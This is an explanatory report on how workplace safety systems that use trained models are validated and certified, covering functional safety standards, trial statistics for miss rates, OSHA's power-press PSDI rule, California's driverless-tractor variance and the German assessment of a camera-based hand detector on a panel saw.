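# Validation, documentation and audit of machine-learning safety systems in regulated workplaces

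## How workplace safety devices are tested, and why trained models are different

Machine-learning safety systems use a trained model to protect people at work. Some stop a machine when a hand comes near the blade. Others warn a crane operator that someone is standing under the load, or detect early signs of failure in a chemical plant. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by an engineer. Developers give it thousands of labelled pictures or sensor readings, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs mostly match the labels.

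Factories had automatic safety devices long before machine learning, and there are settled ways of testing them. These devices fall under functional safety, the engineering discipline of making control systems carry out their safety functions reliably and fail to a safe state. A safety function is a function of a machine or plant whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping a press when a hand reaches into it. For most machines the safe state is "off", so a broken wire or a power cut should stop the machine. A walking robot is an exception because it falls over when it loses power, so switching it off creates a new hazard (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*).

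### A light curtain on a press

A mechanical press shapes sheet metal between two dies, and on many presses the operator loads each piece by hand. A light curtain is a row of light beams across the opening. When something interrupts a beam, the control system stops the press.

The work starts with the manufacturer's risk assessment, as described in *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a manual from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The manufacturer defines the machine's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and lists the hazards in every phase of its life, including cleaning and fault-clearing. It then estimates each risk as if no protection existed yet. To reduce the risks, it first tries to design the hazard away, then adds safeguards, and may rely on warnings in the manual only where technical protection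 is not reasonably possible. The safeguard also has to suit the hazard. Flying metal, for example, calls for a solid guard because a light curtain can't stop it.

How reliable the safety function must be depends on whether the injury would normally be irreversible, whether the operator enters the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spends more than a twentieth of the operating time there, and whether the operator could get out of the way. On a fast, hand-fed press, the injury would normally be irreversible, exposure is above these limits, and the operator has little chance of getting out of the way. The safety function must therefore meet performance level (PL) e, the highest level on the a-to-e scale in the standard ISO 13849-1. If the dies closed slowly enough for the operator to pull back, the required level would be PL d.

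Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, meaning a failure that leaves the safety function unable to act. A second scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), has four steps and comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The years in the table assume the machine runs day and night.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in about | Corresponding SIL |
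|---|---|---|---|
| PL c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years | within SIL 1 |
| PL d | 0.1 to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years | SIL 2 |
| PL e | 0.01 to 0.1 in a million | 1,140 to 11,400 years | SIL 3 |

Observing such a rare failure could take a thousand years, so designers calculate its rate from the expected life of the components, the number of redundant channels, the share of faults that automatic self-tests catch, and the precautions against a single cause disabling both channels. Hauke and colleagues work through the example of a paper-cutting guillotine, which also needs PL e. Its control system has two channels, one built on a microcontroller and the other on a custom chip, so that a flaw in one design is unlikely to be in the other. Each channel alone would fail dangerously about once in 31 years, and self-tests catch 98.6% of the dangerous faults. With both channels and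 the self-tests, the calculated rate is 0.097 dangerous failures per million hours, or roughly one in 1,180 years, which is just within the PL e limit.

A reliable light curtain is still useless if it stands too close to the dies. The press needs time to stop before the hand arrives, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard ISO 13855, calls the distance this requires the separation distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula:

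S = (K × T) + D + Z

K is the approach speed, 2,000 mm per second for a hand or arm and 1,600 for a walking person. T is the total time from the moment the sensor reacts until the danger has ended, including the electronics and the braking of the press. D (D_DS in the standard) is how far a hand can push through or past the beams before they react, and Z covers supplementary allowances. With a total time of 0.2 seconds, the curtain must stand 400 mm away before any allowance. If a worn brake adds 0.05 seconds, the distance grows by 100 mm, and a curtain left at the old distance no longer gives full protection. This is why the American workplace regulator OSHA, in its *Machine Guarding eTool*, tells employers to measure the stopping time with an instrument and recommends the same instrument for periodic rechecks. If a camera system using a trained model takes 0.1 seconds longer than a light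 curtain to produce a result, it has to react to a hand 200 mm further out.

The next steps are verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what is needed in its real setting. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), phrases these as "have we built it right?" and "have we built the right thing?" For the press, verification means rechecking the failure calculation and deliberately causing faults to see whether the control system responds as specified. Validation means interrupting the curtain during the closing stroke of the actual press and trying to reach over, under and around the curtain. Hauke and colleagues advise that people outside the design team do this work, with greater independence for higher required levels.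 The test reports go into the manufacturer's technical file with the drawings and the risk assessment.

An outside body may also carry out a type examination, studying a sample and the design documents before the product goes on sale. European law requires some form of outside assessment for certain products. The certificate covers the design and the sample, but not how a particular workshop mounts the curtain. The manufacturer remains responsible for making every later unit match the sample.

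After installation, the employer is mainly responsible for checking that safety devices still work. Britain's *Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* require the employer to have power presses, with their guards and protection devices, thoroughly examined every six months, or every twelve if the press has only fixed guards, and again after any exceptional event that could have impaired the protection. The examiner must notify the employer of defects at once, and the employer must fix them before using the press again. *Procedures for daily inspection and testing of mechanical power presses*, a leaflet from Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also calls for an appointed person to inspect and test each press within the first four hours of every working period and after tool-setting. The *Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations (Northern Ireland)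 1999* require a signed certificate, with the date and time, stating that every guard and device is in position and effective. State inspectors visit only some workplaces, but when they do, they can read these records, compare them with the machine and order the employer to stop using an unsafe press.

### What the hourly rate leaves out

All of this testing works because any sufficiently thick opaque object interrupts a beam. ISO can therefore define detection capability as the ability to detect a specified test piece in a specified zone. A rod of the right diameter can represent any finger, bare or gloved, so an inspector who passes it through the light curtain each morning has tested whether the curtain detects fingers.

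There is no equivalent test rod for a camera with a trained model. The model may detect one hand and miss another of the same size because the glove is the same colour as the workpiece. The hourly rates in the table cover only component failures, such as a dead sensor, a relay welded shut or a flipped memory cell. A model can mistake a hand for a piece of wood even when every component is working, and the calculation does not include that error. A statement that a hand detector on a panel saw reaches PL d may therefore be correct about its electronics without showing how often it misses a hand.

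The standards have a category for errors of this sort. Hauke and colleagues distinguish random component failures from systematic failures, whose causes can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating methods or the documentation. Redundancy protects poorly against systematic failures. In one of their examples, a voltage surge disables both controllers of a two-channel system at once. Similarly, if two channels run copies of one model on the same image, both will miss the same hand. Achieving a performance level therefore also requires precautions against systematic failure, including a disciplined way of writing software. However, those precautions depend on having a specification to write the software from.

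Developers of a guillotine's software first write down what the software must do, including how quickly it must respond and how it must react to each detected fault. They derive a technical design from these requirements, then write the code from the design. The programmer goes through the code with colleagues, comparing it with the design. If the machine misbehaves, an engineer can trace the fault to a wrong line or a missing requirement.

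For a hand detector, the specification would be something like "recognise every hand". Nobody can expand that into a complete list of the pixel patterns that count as a hand, so training examples take the place of a detailed specification. Developers can verify the code that runs the training, as the IET notes, but they cannot trace each learned parameter back to a requirement. The guidance repeats an anecdote about a model that was meant to recognise fish in pictures but had learned to detect the fingers holding them. Testing would not have exposed the mistake if someone was holding the fish in every test picture.

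Ordinary specifications have gaps too. The same guidance gives the example of a rule that no vehicle shall pass a red light, which overlooks a police officer waving traffic through. Trained models seem to differ in degree, but by a lot. In conventional software, someone can find the missing clause and add it, whereas with a trained model it may be hard even to identify the missing case, and retraining to cover it can change the answers in cases that worked before.

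Most safety applications use a frozen model, one whose parameters do not change while it is in use. A model that kept learning would, in effect, become a new, untested device with each update. The IET calls such learning inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards, which require an impact assessment and new verification and validation before a changed system returns to service.

A workshop can change even when the model is frozen. The employer may buy gloves in another colour, someone may replace the lamps, or dust may settle on the lens. Any such difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use is a distribution shift. The hardware self-tests will probably not detect it, since nothing has broken. Developers can state the operating conditions, meaning the range of places, lighting, people, tasks and equipment for which they have validated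 the system, and then monitor whether the site stays within them. Light curtains have operating conditions too. ISO's distances apply to people aged 14 or older who are walking or reaching, and do not cover running, jumping or falling. Those conditions fit on a page and a supervisor can check them by looking, but it is much harder to see whether a new glove lies outside what a model has learned.

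### How many trials it takes

If nobody can verify a model against a complete specification, the obvious alternative is to try it out many times. Suppose it misses a hand with probability p on each approach, and the approaches are independent of one another. The chance of n approaches without a single miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

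(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. So 300 trials without a miss show only that a system's miss rate is below about 1%.

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit of PL d, takes about three million hours without a failure. One machine running day and night would need about 340 years. A thousand machines could do it in about four months, but only if someone noticed every failure. In ordinary use many failures would go unnoticed, because there is no sign that the model missed a hand if the blade didn't touch it.

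Counting approaches instead of hours looks far more manageable. Showing fewer than one miss in 10,000 approaches takes about 30,000 approaches without a miss, which a team can stage in 500 hours at one a minute. If one miss occurs, the total rises to about 47,000. But a miss rate per approach is easy to confuse with a miss rate per hour. On a machine where a hand comes dangerously close once an hour, one miss in 10,000 approaches means 100 misses per million hours, a hundred times the upper limit of PL d. To stay within that limit, dangerous approaches would have to happen no more than once in 100 hours. The number of trials to require therefore depends on how often people will need the protection.

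With enough money and time, a tester can run 30,000 trials, but making them independent and representative is harder. Thirty thousand video frames of one person's hand on one afternoon are close to a single trial. Suppose 30 people make 1,000 approaches each, and whether the model detects a hand depends entirely on whose hand and glove it is. The test then has about 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is around 10%, a thousand times higher than if all 30,000 trials were independent.

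The trials must also resemble the work. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 approaches involved gloves, but one in five does in the workshop. Even with no misses in the trials, the miss rate could be as high as 1% with gloves, and so about one in 500 overall. The claim of one in 10,000 would hold only for the trials' mix of gloved and bare hands. Test pictures also need to be separate from the training pictures, or the test partly measures memory, and the IET suggests separate teams for development and testing. Simulated images can add rare situations at low cost, but they are only as representative as the simulation.

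Nobody ran the press for a thousand years either, but its designers could take failure data for each part from manufacturers or field experience and combine the figures by calculation. A trained model can't be divided into parts with known miss rates. The IET therefore considers it unlikely that testing alone can demonstrate the failure rates in the standards, and asks for other arguments alongside testing.

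### What the system is relied on for

The usual way to justify a system's safety is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It begins with a claim, such as that a saw stops before the blade can seriously injure a hand, then breaks it into smaller claims about detection, electronics and braking, and gives evidence for each. For systems with trained models, the IET describes an order of preference taken from a 2024 technical report by the standards bodies ISO and IEC. Developers should first apply existing standards wherever they fit, which often covers much of the system. Where the standards do not fit, developers should identify the principle behind the requirement and show that they have met it by other means. If that fails too, they should not use the model where its errors could affect safety, or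 should add a conventional limit that the model cannot override.

How much evidence a safety case needs depends on the system's role. A protective device is equipment that the law or a standard accepts as sufficient protection against a hazard, such as the light curtain on the press. There may be no other protection between the operator's hand and the dies, so a missed detection can result in an amputation. A trained model in this role needs both sound electronics and a defensible upper bound on its miss rate, including for the people and conditions it handles worst.

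An assistance system lowers the risk but must not replace the required protective device. In the robot cell built by Ding and colleagues, a certified light curtain triggers the protective stop. The robot also carries a laser scanner, an assistance system that halts it in front of obstacles. They left the scanner out of the certified safety argument because nobody had established its reliability or its independence from the rest of the robot. Weaker evidence can be enough for an assistance system, which has to provide some benefit without interfering with the required protection. A detector that misses one hand in twenty would still prevent 95% of the injuries that the guard fails to prevent, as long as people don't take more risks because of it.

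An advisory system only warns or reports and leaves the action to a person. Its usefulness depends on its miss rate, whether its warnings come early enough, and whether workers still heed them. If a camera raises five false alarms a day and one real alarm in a five-day week, about 4% of its alarms are genuine, and workers will reasonably learn to ignore it. Testing the model on stored images cannot show whether workers will keep responding to its warnings, so someone also has to observe people working with it.

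A detector sold as an assistance system can become a protective device as people come to rely on it, even if nobody decides that they should. An employer who removes a guard because the detector has worked well for a year is now using the detector as a protective device, and a year without an accident is far too little evidence to support that use.

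## Two American rules that made automation prove itself: power presses and driverless tractors

A light curtain on a power press normally only stops the ram, the moving upper part, when a hand comes near. The operator starts each stroke with two push-buttons or a foot pedal. Under presence sensing device initiation (PSDI), the light curtain also starts the next stroke once the operator's hand is out of the press.

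OSHA wrote a full procedure for proving PSDI safe, with certificates, outside validation and yearly rechecks, but no press has ever completed it. That makes PSDI relevant here, though it involves no machine learning. California has faced a related problem with driverless tractors, which use cameras and a trained model to avoid people. In both cases the regulator let one company try the technology under an experimental variance, which is temporary permission to depart from a rule and test another way of protecting workers.

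### Starting a press with a light curtain

PSDI works only on a press with a clutch and brake that can stop the ram in mid-stroke. The operator places a piece of metal on the lower die and withdraws both hands, and the press then strokes without anyone touching a button. OSHA (2004) explained in a review of its PSDI rule that manual controls are slower and more tiring. Two-hand buttons also don't protect a colleague who reaches in while the operator is pressing them.

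Under PSDI, a faulty light curtain can start the press while a hand is still inside, if it detects the hand going in and then wrongly signals that the hand has gone. With manual controls, the press stays still until someone starts it. OSHA's first press standard, which it based on the industry standard ANSI B11.1 in 1971, allowed light curtains as safeguards but prohibited using them to start a press.

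Interlake Stamping, a metalworking company in Willoughby, Ohio, asked for a permanent exemption in 1974, then proposed an experiment to show that PSDI would keep workers at least as safe as the standard did, according to OSHA's *Interlake Stamping Corp.; Revocation of an Experimental Variance and Interim Order* (2014). OSHA granted a one-year variance in August 1976, relying on a Swedish safety board's report that light curtains used this way had caused no accidents there. The variance covered five presses (OSHA, 1977). OSHA extended it four times, into 1982. The last extension gave the Purdue Research Foundation time to observe the presses and develop approval procedures for wider use. A separate interim order then let Interlake keep using PSDI until 2013.

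Interlake told OSHA that in 36 years it never had a worker injured while using PSDI. It also reported that productivity on these presses rose 30% in the first five years.

The injury record is reassuring, but it covers few presses. OSHA found two PSDI presses when it visited in 2012, so the 36 years amount to somewhere between 72 and 180 press-years. The federal research institute NIOSH put amputations at 6 to 7 per 1,000 press workers, apparently per year. At that rate, with one operator per press, a shop with average protection would expect between about 0.5 and just over 1 amputation over the whole period, and would have roughly a 30% to 60% chance of the same clean record. OSHA did not have to rely on Interlake's numbers alone, because Sweden and Germany had much longer experience with PSDI and engineers already understood how light curtains fail.

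### What the 1988 rule requires

OSHA lifted the ban in March 1988, subject to conditions. *Presence Sensing Device Initiation (PSDI) Standard* (eCFR, 2020), from the government's online edition of federal regulations, divides the work between the manufacturer, the employer and a validator, an independent organisation that OSHA has recognised for this role.

| When | Who certifies | What the validator does |
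|---|---|---|
| Before installation | The manufacturer certifies the design | Reviews the design and test data, witnesses some of the tests and validates the certificate |
| Before first use | The employer certifies the installation | Tests the installation or reviews the employer's tests, then validates the certificate |
| Every year, and after a significant change or the failure of a critical component | The employer inspects, tests and recertifies | Repeats the check of the installation |

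If a press misses its yearly revalidation, the employer must stop using PSDI on it. The most demanding technical condition is that no single failure or operating error may injure anyone at the dies. The manufacturer has to analyse how each part could fail and what would happen if it did.

The rule also requires the manufacturer to measure at least 25 stops from each of three crankshaft positions, first with an unused brake, then with one half worn and one 90% worn, for a total of at least 225 stops. Circuit boards must work from −20 to 50 °C and at 99% humidity. The light curtain must detect any object more than about 32 mm across, and its separation distance includes a double allowance for brake wear.

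Once the press is in use, someone must check the light curtain with a test rod at the start of every shift and after every die change. A label on the press shows the required distance, the validator's name and the date of the last validation, so an operator can see whether the validation is current. The employer keeps the calculations and measurements for OSHA to inspect. If part of the safety system fails, or someone is hurt at the dies, the employer must tell the validator within five days.

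A validation also lapses if the press's operating conditions, including its surroundings and the work it does, change significantly, though routine die changes don't count. A similar provision would make sense for a trained model, but it would have to specify which changes make the validation lapse.

The rule allows sensors other than light curtains, so on paper a camera could qualify. The employer must show by tests and analysis that the alternative is as safe as a light curtain and as reliable over the long term, obtain validation, and notify OSHA three months before using it.

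### Why nobody would validate

OSHA expected testing laboratories and industry bodies to apply for recognition, but none did. Yearly revalidation would have brought them a steady income, and OSHA thought their liability would be limited because they only had to validate what someone else had certified. Oregon OSHA's directive *Power Presses* (1989) states that, apart from the provisions on recognising validators, the rule would take effect only when OSHA had recognised one. The ban therefore continued in practice. Two organisations had briefly shown interest by 2004, but neither pursued it.

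For its 2004 review, OSHA interviewed eight people from industry and unions. The industry interviewees all blamed the single-failure condition first. A mechanical press has one brake, one clutch and one transmission. If one of them breaks suddenly, the ram may keep moving, and duplicated electronics cannot stop it. Such failures are rare, but they have injured people. So a validator would have had to sign a statement that no engineer could support. *OSHA looks to update its mechanical power press standard* (Barlas, 2021) reports that the Precision Metalforming Association, a trade body, told OSHA in 2007 that the rule held validators to an "unattainable standard".

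Liability made signing riskier, because injured workers quite often sued press manufacturers and a validator would have shared the manufacturer's exposure. The work was also unfamiliar. Laboratories usually test one kind of product, such as a hard hat, against a standard written for it, but here they would have had to judge a press, a sensor, a control system and an installation together.

Some conditions would have been expensive for employers too. Rockford Systems, a machine-safeguarding company, told OSHA that the required bearing inspections would mean taking a press apart every year and losing one to five days of production. It also objected to needing the validator's approval before adjusting the brake monitor, the device that checks whether the press still stops quickly enough.

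The small size of the market probably also contributed, although the interviewees did not mention it. OSHA estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 presses of the right type were in use, and shipments of new mechanical presses fell from 1,342 in 1999 to 611 in 2002. Most users were small firms, which could keep their manual controls without any validation. They could also use PSDI on hydraulic presses, because the standard did not cover them. One interviewee, James Barrett of Link, thought hydraulic presses were more likely to fail than mechanical ones because they have more parts that can fail.

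All eight interviewees sat on the committees behind the ANSI B11 standards, whose 2001 edition for mechanical presses allows PSDI with no outside validation. They had their own alternative to promote, so their account of the laboratories' thinking deserves some caution, though the objection about the single brake holds regardless.

OSHA had taken the idea of outside validation from Germany and Sweden, where the government certified this equipment. In the United States, OSHA left validation to private organisations that were free to decline. All of them declined, and employers had no other way to comply.

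In 2011 OSHA told Interlake to apply for a permanent variance, then proposed additional conditions after inspecting the plant. Interlake replied in September 2013 that meeting them would be too costly and that it had disconnected the system. OSHA revoked the variance in March 2014.

The validation requirement is still in force. OSHA's 2004 review favoured bringing the whole press standard into line with ANSI B11.1, and OSHA's *Presence sensing device initiation (PSDI)* (2007) describes an early notice that new rules were in preparation. The agency then dropped the effort, and asked industry for information again in July 2021. A March 2026 copy of OSHA's list of official notices on the press standard shows no later change to the rule and no recognition of a validator. The list includes a September 2025 notice about extending approval for the rule's paperwork. OSHA (2003) had already acknowledged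 that this paperwork took no time because there was no one to validate the certificates.

### Driverless tractors in California

California requires every self-propelled farm machine to have an operator at the controls while it is moving. The present wording dates from 1977, and federal rules contain no equivalent. Cal/OSHA inspects workplaces and grants experimental variances, while the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board writes the rules and decides on petitions to change them. In 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers petitioned the Board to allow driverless machines, and the Board refused in 2019.

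Cal/OSHA then spent nineteen months negotiating a variance with Monarch Tractor, maker of an electric self-driving tractor, and approved it in August 2021. *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2022), Cal/OSHA's assessment of a later petition, includes the full terms as an attachment. The variance covered three tractors, listed by serial number, at two vineyards. Each tractor had eight cameras and a neural network that recognised people. It had to sound and show a warning when someone was 5 to 10 metres away in its path, brake at 2 to 5 metres, and stop before anyone came within about 2 metres. Its top speed was 5 km/h. It stopped if bad conditions disabled the sensors or if it lost the navigation signal.

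The trial had three stages. For the first 500 hours or first year, whichever was longer, a trained operator stayed on board. For another 500 hours, the tractor could run without an operator on board if someone on site could watch its video and stop it remotely. These two stages together had to include all four seasons. In the third stage, driverless work could continue under remote supervision, with reports every six months. Any close call, injury or accident in the first two stages barred the company from advancing to the next stage.

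After each stage Monarch had to report the hours and distance covered, the collision-avoidance incidents, and any hardware or software upgrade to the neural-network computer. It had to investigate every injury, unintended contact and known close call, looking for causes such as dust, glare or a person hidden by the crop. Workers had to wear high-visibility vests and were trained to use the emergency stops. Signs around the field gave contact details for someone who could stop the tractor quickly. Inspectors could arrive unannounced and interview workers in private.

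In December 2021, before the trial had finished, Monarch petitioned for a general rule allowing driverless machines if their manufacturer certified that the technology had passed similar stages. It reported 590 hours of autonomous operation, 40,498 detections of people and no injuries.

Berg judged this too little to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a person at the controls. Cal/OSHA also wanted results from different crops, terrain and extremes of weather. When its staff visited in February 2022, they found that the workers had been moved out of the field where the tractor was being tested, which defeated the purpose of the trial. Berg gives no reason for this, but the terms of the variance created an incentive to keep workers away, because a single close call would have delayed the next stage.

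By the arithmetic that applies to hand detectors, 590 hours without an injury show only that injuries happen less than about once in 200 hours. The tractor's 40,498 logged detections don't establish how often it misses people, because the log can't include anyone it failed to detect, and one person walking alongside may account for many entries. If they had been 40,498 independent encounters with no one missed, the miss rate would be below about one in 13,500. In the second stage, the remote operator had to record any failure to warn or brake that they noticed. But they were only required to check the video twice an hour and after each alert, and a person the model misses may trigger no alert.

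The Cal/OSHA Standards Board's staff reached the same conclusion about the dataset's size in the *Proposed Petition Decision*. The Board rejected the petition four to three in June 2022, according to an equipment dealers' association (*FWEDA*, 2022). By then Monarch was citing more than 1,300 hours over two years without an accident, injury or close call (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). The company argued that removing the driver protects them from rollovers and pesticide spray.

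Several Board members objected that no union or worker organisation had taken part in the trial. "You have to have representative workers involved in this at some point," said the chair, David Thomas, in Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*. The Washington Times (2022) reported that government and labour leaders argued immigrant farmworkers might be too afraid to raise safety concerns. If so, a trial that relies on workers' reports will undercount close calls.

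Cal/OSHA relaxed its position in 2024 with a memo allowing driverless machines where no workers are in the danger zone. The Board convened growers, manufacturers, unions and academics, who found almost no injury data, since accident reports rarely distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* describes the options Board staff then put forward. The state could allow only light, slow machines near people, require a safety driver or observer during testing, make Cal/OSHA approve each machine before sale, or leave the rule alone. The California Farm Bureau replied that regulatory uncertainty would deter investment. Connie Bowen, a farm-technology investor, argued that young companies raising money on 18-month cycles would go out of business if they had to wait a year or more for permits. Rob Carrion of the Operating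 Engineers union wanted more information on incidents and near misses first.

The operator requirement was still in place in late August 2026, when *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?* (Coryell, 2026) described its effect on machines that treat vine disease with ultraviolet lamps instead of sprays. Monarch's variance was due to end that month unless Cal/OSHA extended it. The Cal/OSHA Standards Board scheduled a first stakeholder meeting on new rules for 1 December 2026, and its *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists the sections to be amended as "TBD".

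### Can an exemption supply the evidence?

In 1988, OSHA cited Interlake's experiment, along with experience abroad, as a reason to lift the ban. But the experiment did not test the approval procedure. Interlake ran its presses for decades without a validator, so its experience could not show that nobody would agree to be one. If OSHA had asked a laboratory to validate one of the five presses under the draft rule, the problem with the single brake would probably have come up before the rule was final.

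In California the state's own staff examined the trial, so finding a validator was not a problem. But the trial did not measure how often the tractor failed to detect people, and it was too small to make up for this by counting injuries. At Monarch's pace of about 650 hours a year, a million hours would take about 1,500 years.

A better trial seems to have been possible with the same three tractors. Workers could have done their normal jobs in the field during the first stage, when a driver was on board ready to brake, while separate cameras recorded them. Reviewers could then have compared the recordings with the tractor's log and counted the people it failed to detect. The company should report any misses, but a miss should not automatically disqualify it, because that would give it a strong reason to avoid finding one.

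Even so, the results would apply only to the conditions of the trial. The variance protected people by requiring vests, limiting speed and excluding one vineyard's slopes, so its data can't show how the tractor responds to someone without a vest on a hillside. A general permission would have to keep those limits or wait for trials without them, and each additional machine, crop or type of terrain needs some evidence of its own. Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards, proxy data in autonomous agriculture* quotes Michael Miiller of the state's winegrape growers as saying that the industry needs data to change the law but has to collect them under the existing law. By late 2025, only Monarch had obtained a variance, although Agtonomy, another company, had applied.

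If California chooses to approve each machine before sale, Cal/OSHA will do the work that OSHA left to volunteers, and employers will at least have somewhere to apply. Agri-Pulse reports that Miiller worries hundreds of applications from dozens of manufacturers would overwhelm the agency.

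## An AI hand detector on a panel saw

OSHA left the validation of presses to private laboratories, which declined the work. In Germany, the statutory accident insurers examine machines themselves, and they pay for treatment and pensions when a machine injures someone. In 2019 BGHM, the insurer for the wood and metal trades, asked the insurers' research institute, IFA, to assess a saw that uses a trained model to detect hands near the blade. IFA completed its tests in May 2022 (IFA, 2024).

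On a panel saw, or sliding table saw, the operator lays a board on a sliding table and guides it by hand past a circular blade. The required blade guard is a hood that covers the blade above the board and contains chips and dust. It protects hands only when it is fitted and lowered to the board. In 59% of the accidents described in 99 BGHM investigation reports, nobody had fitted the guard, according to *Tisch- und Formatkreissägemaschinen* (2019), guidance from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation.

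Engineers have long looked for a safeguard that works without the operator's cooperation. Reinert, Schwaneberg and colleagues were already investigating contactless finger detection in *Finger and hand protection on circular table and panel saws* (2009). Hand Guard, from the German saw maker Altendorf, reached the market in 2022. Two cameras watch an area of 1,558 by 1,262 mm, and a trained model searches their images for hands. When a hand is in danger, the saw unit drops below the table in 50 to 210 milliseconds. This doesn't damage the blade or the board, and the saw is ready again within 20 seconds. These figures come from BG BAU's *Sicherheitsvorrichtungen an Formatkreissägen* (2023), in which the construction trade's insurer lists saw safety devices that it subsidises.

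### What the examiners asked for

Panel saws are on the European list of especially dangerous machines, and no standard existed for a camera-based hand detector, so BGHM and IFA first had to write the requirements. IFA compared the specification with these requirements in the concept phase, then tested the system itself in the type examination. One main focus was whether the model still recognised hands when skin colour, dirt on the skin, tattoos, lighting and hand position varied. BGHM then carried out its own type examination of the complete saw and certified it.

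Altendorf (2022) names three conditions for the certificate:

- The system had to work at hand speeds of up to 2 metres per second, typical of a reflex or a slip.
- It had to reach PL c, the level already required of panel saws.
- Its hand detection had to be adequately reliable, judged by criteria for autonomous and AI systems.

The first two conditions have numbers, but PL c covers only component failures. The third condition concerns how often the model fails to detect a hand, and Altendorf gives no number for it.

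IFA's two-page public summary doesn't give the number of participants, hand approaches to the blade, or hands the model missed. Altendorf mentions "thousands of material, design and functional tests", which could include any number of hand tests. Four variants of each of the five factors make 1,024 combinations, so even 3,000 approaches would test each combination only about three times. If the approaches were independent and the model missed none of the hands, its overall miss rate would be below about one in 1,000, but the rate could still be far higher for dark, dirty hands in poor light.

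### Half a metre at slipping speed

A Danish-language dealer's listing, werktuigen.dk's *Formatrundsav ALTENDORF HAND GUARD*, puts the time for lowering and stopping the saw unit at under a quarter of a second. Without any allowances, the separation distance at 2 metres per second is then:

2,000 mm/s × 0.25 s = 500 mm

With BG BAU's figures for the drop, the distance is 100 to 420 mm. The range probably reflects how high the blade is above the table, since a higher blade has further to drop.

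The quarter of a second starts when the system has registered a hand, so it apparently excludes the time taken to capture the pictures and recognise the hand. If the blade is in the middle of the monitored area, the nearest edges are about 630 mm away. That leaves roughly 0.07 seconds for recognition before the hand is within 500 mm.

People who use these saws often have their hands much closer than that. A hand 150 mm from the blade that slips towards it at 2 metres per second arrives in 0.075 seconds, while the drop can take up to 0.21 seconds. The protection therefore depends heavily on the distance at which a hand triggers the drop. If that distance is too long, the saw interrupts ordinary cuts, and if it is too short, a fast-slipping hand may reach the blade before it drops. Neither IFA's summary nor Altendorf's account of the certificate gives this distance or the hand's starting position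 in the 2-metre-per-second tests.

### The start-up test

Each time the operator starts the machine, the system must detect both of the operator's hands before the blade can turn. The model is frozen, so it learns nothing from this test (whether European machinery law still counts such a model as "self-evolving" is a separate question). According to IFA, the test is only meant to check whether the system can recognise that operator's hands that day.

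This daily test is the nearest equivalent to passing a test rod through a light curtain each morning. It should expose persistent faults, such as a dead camera, a badly soiled lens, or a glove that the model never recognises. It will usually fail to reveal occasional misses. If the model overlooks one hand in 100, the test still passes on about 98 mornings out of 100. The test hands are also presumably in plain view, whereas in a real slip the board may hide half the fingers.

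The system can track more than two hands, but IFA advises a second person at the saw to check first that it detects their hands too. IFA describes nothing that enforces this check, and a worker who tests the system with bare hands and later puts on gloves has not checked that it detects gloved hands.

Equipment can also fail between tests. The insurers' 2017 statement on assistance systems, DGUV's *Sicherheitsanforderungen an Assistenzsysteme von Maschinen*, gives the example of a camera picture that freezes while everyone assumes it is live. It requires a machine to go to a safe state and signal the failure when its assistance system has a control fault. According to Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026), the detector's cameras are synchronised and continuously monitored.

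### Why the blade guard has to stay

Hand Guard passed only as an assistance system. To class it as a protective device, IFA would have needed proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, and considered such proof impossible for a machine-learning system. The saw must therefore keep its ordinary blade guard. Beckers (2025) gives the technical reasons in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*: a tiny change in conditions can alter a model's decision, and nobody can test every situation the model will meet.

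No protective device meets IFA's standard if it is taken literally. A light curtain's electronics occasionally fail, and the blade guard is often missing or set too high. But a light curtain can be checked with a defined test piece, a rod that represents every finger, and engineers can calculate the rate of its remaining failures. An AI hand detector has no equivalent test piece that represents every hand. A model that recognises a dummy hand, or a hundred real ones, may still miss the next because of a bandage or a shadow.

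Some systems avoid the problem by detecting something easier to define. On one make of band saw for the food industry, the operator wears coloured gloves and a camera detects the colour. The glove works somewhat like a test piece, although meat can cover it and the system depends on the operator wearing it. Felder's PCS, a rival system for panel saws, senses the change in electrical capacitance as a hand comes within a few millimetres of the blade. An artificial finger with the right electrical properties should be easier to make than one that looks like every hand. But conductive materials can trigger the system, so it has a key switch to disable it when cutting them.

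A safety system needs more than a definable target. The insurers' test body for food machinery lets a camera replace a required guard only if the system reaches PL d and keeps the standard separation distance. DGUV's *Neue Schutzsysteme in der Nahrungsmittelindustrie* (2020) reports that none of the camera systems presented by then qualified. If the same conditions applied to panel saws, Hand Guard's PL c would disqualify it without any assessment of its model.

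IFA's reasoning is less convincing as an argument against measuring the miss rate. Suppose an operator's hand would otherwise hit the blade once in five years. A detector that misses one such approach in 100 would allow one injury in 500 years of work, a great improvement on a bare blade. Checking for such a rate would take 300 approaches, which a test institute could stage in a few days. Finding 300 sufficiently different people and making the approaches resemble real slips would be harder, but the result would let buyers compare detectors. It would not justify removing the guard, which also protects against chips and dust.

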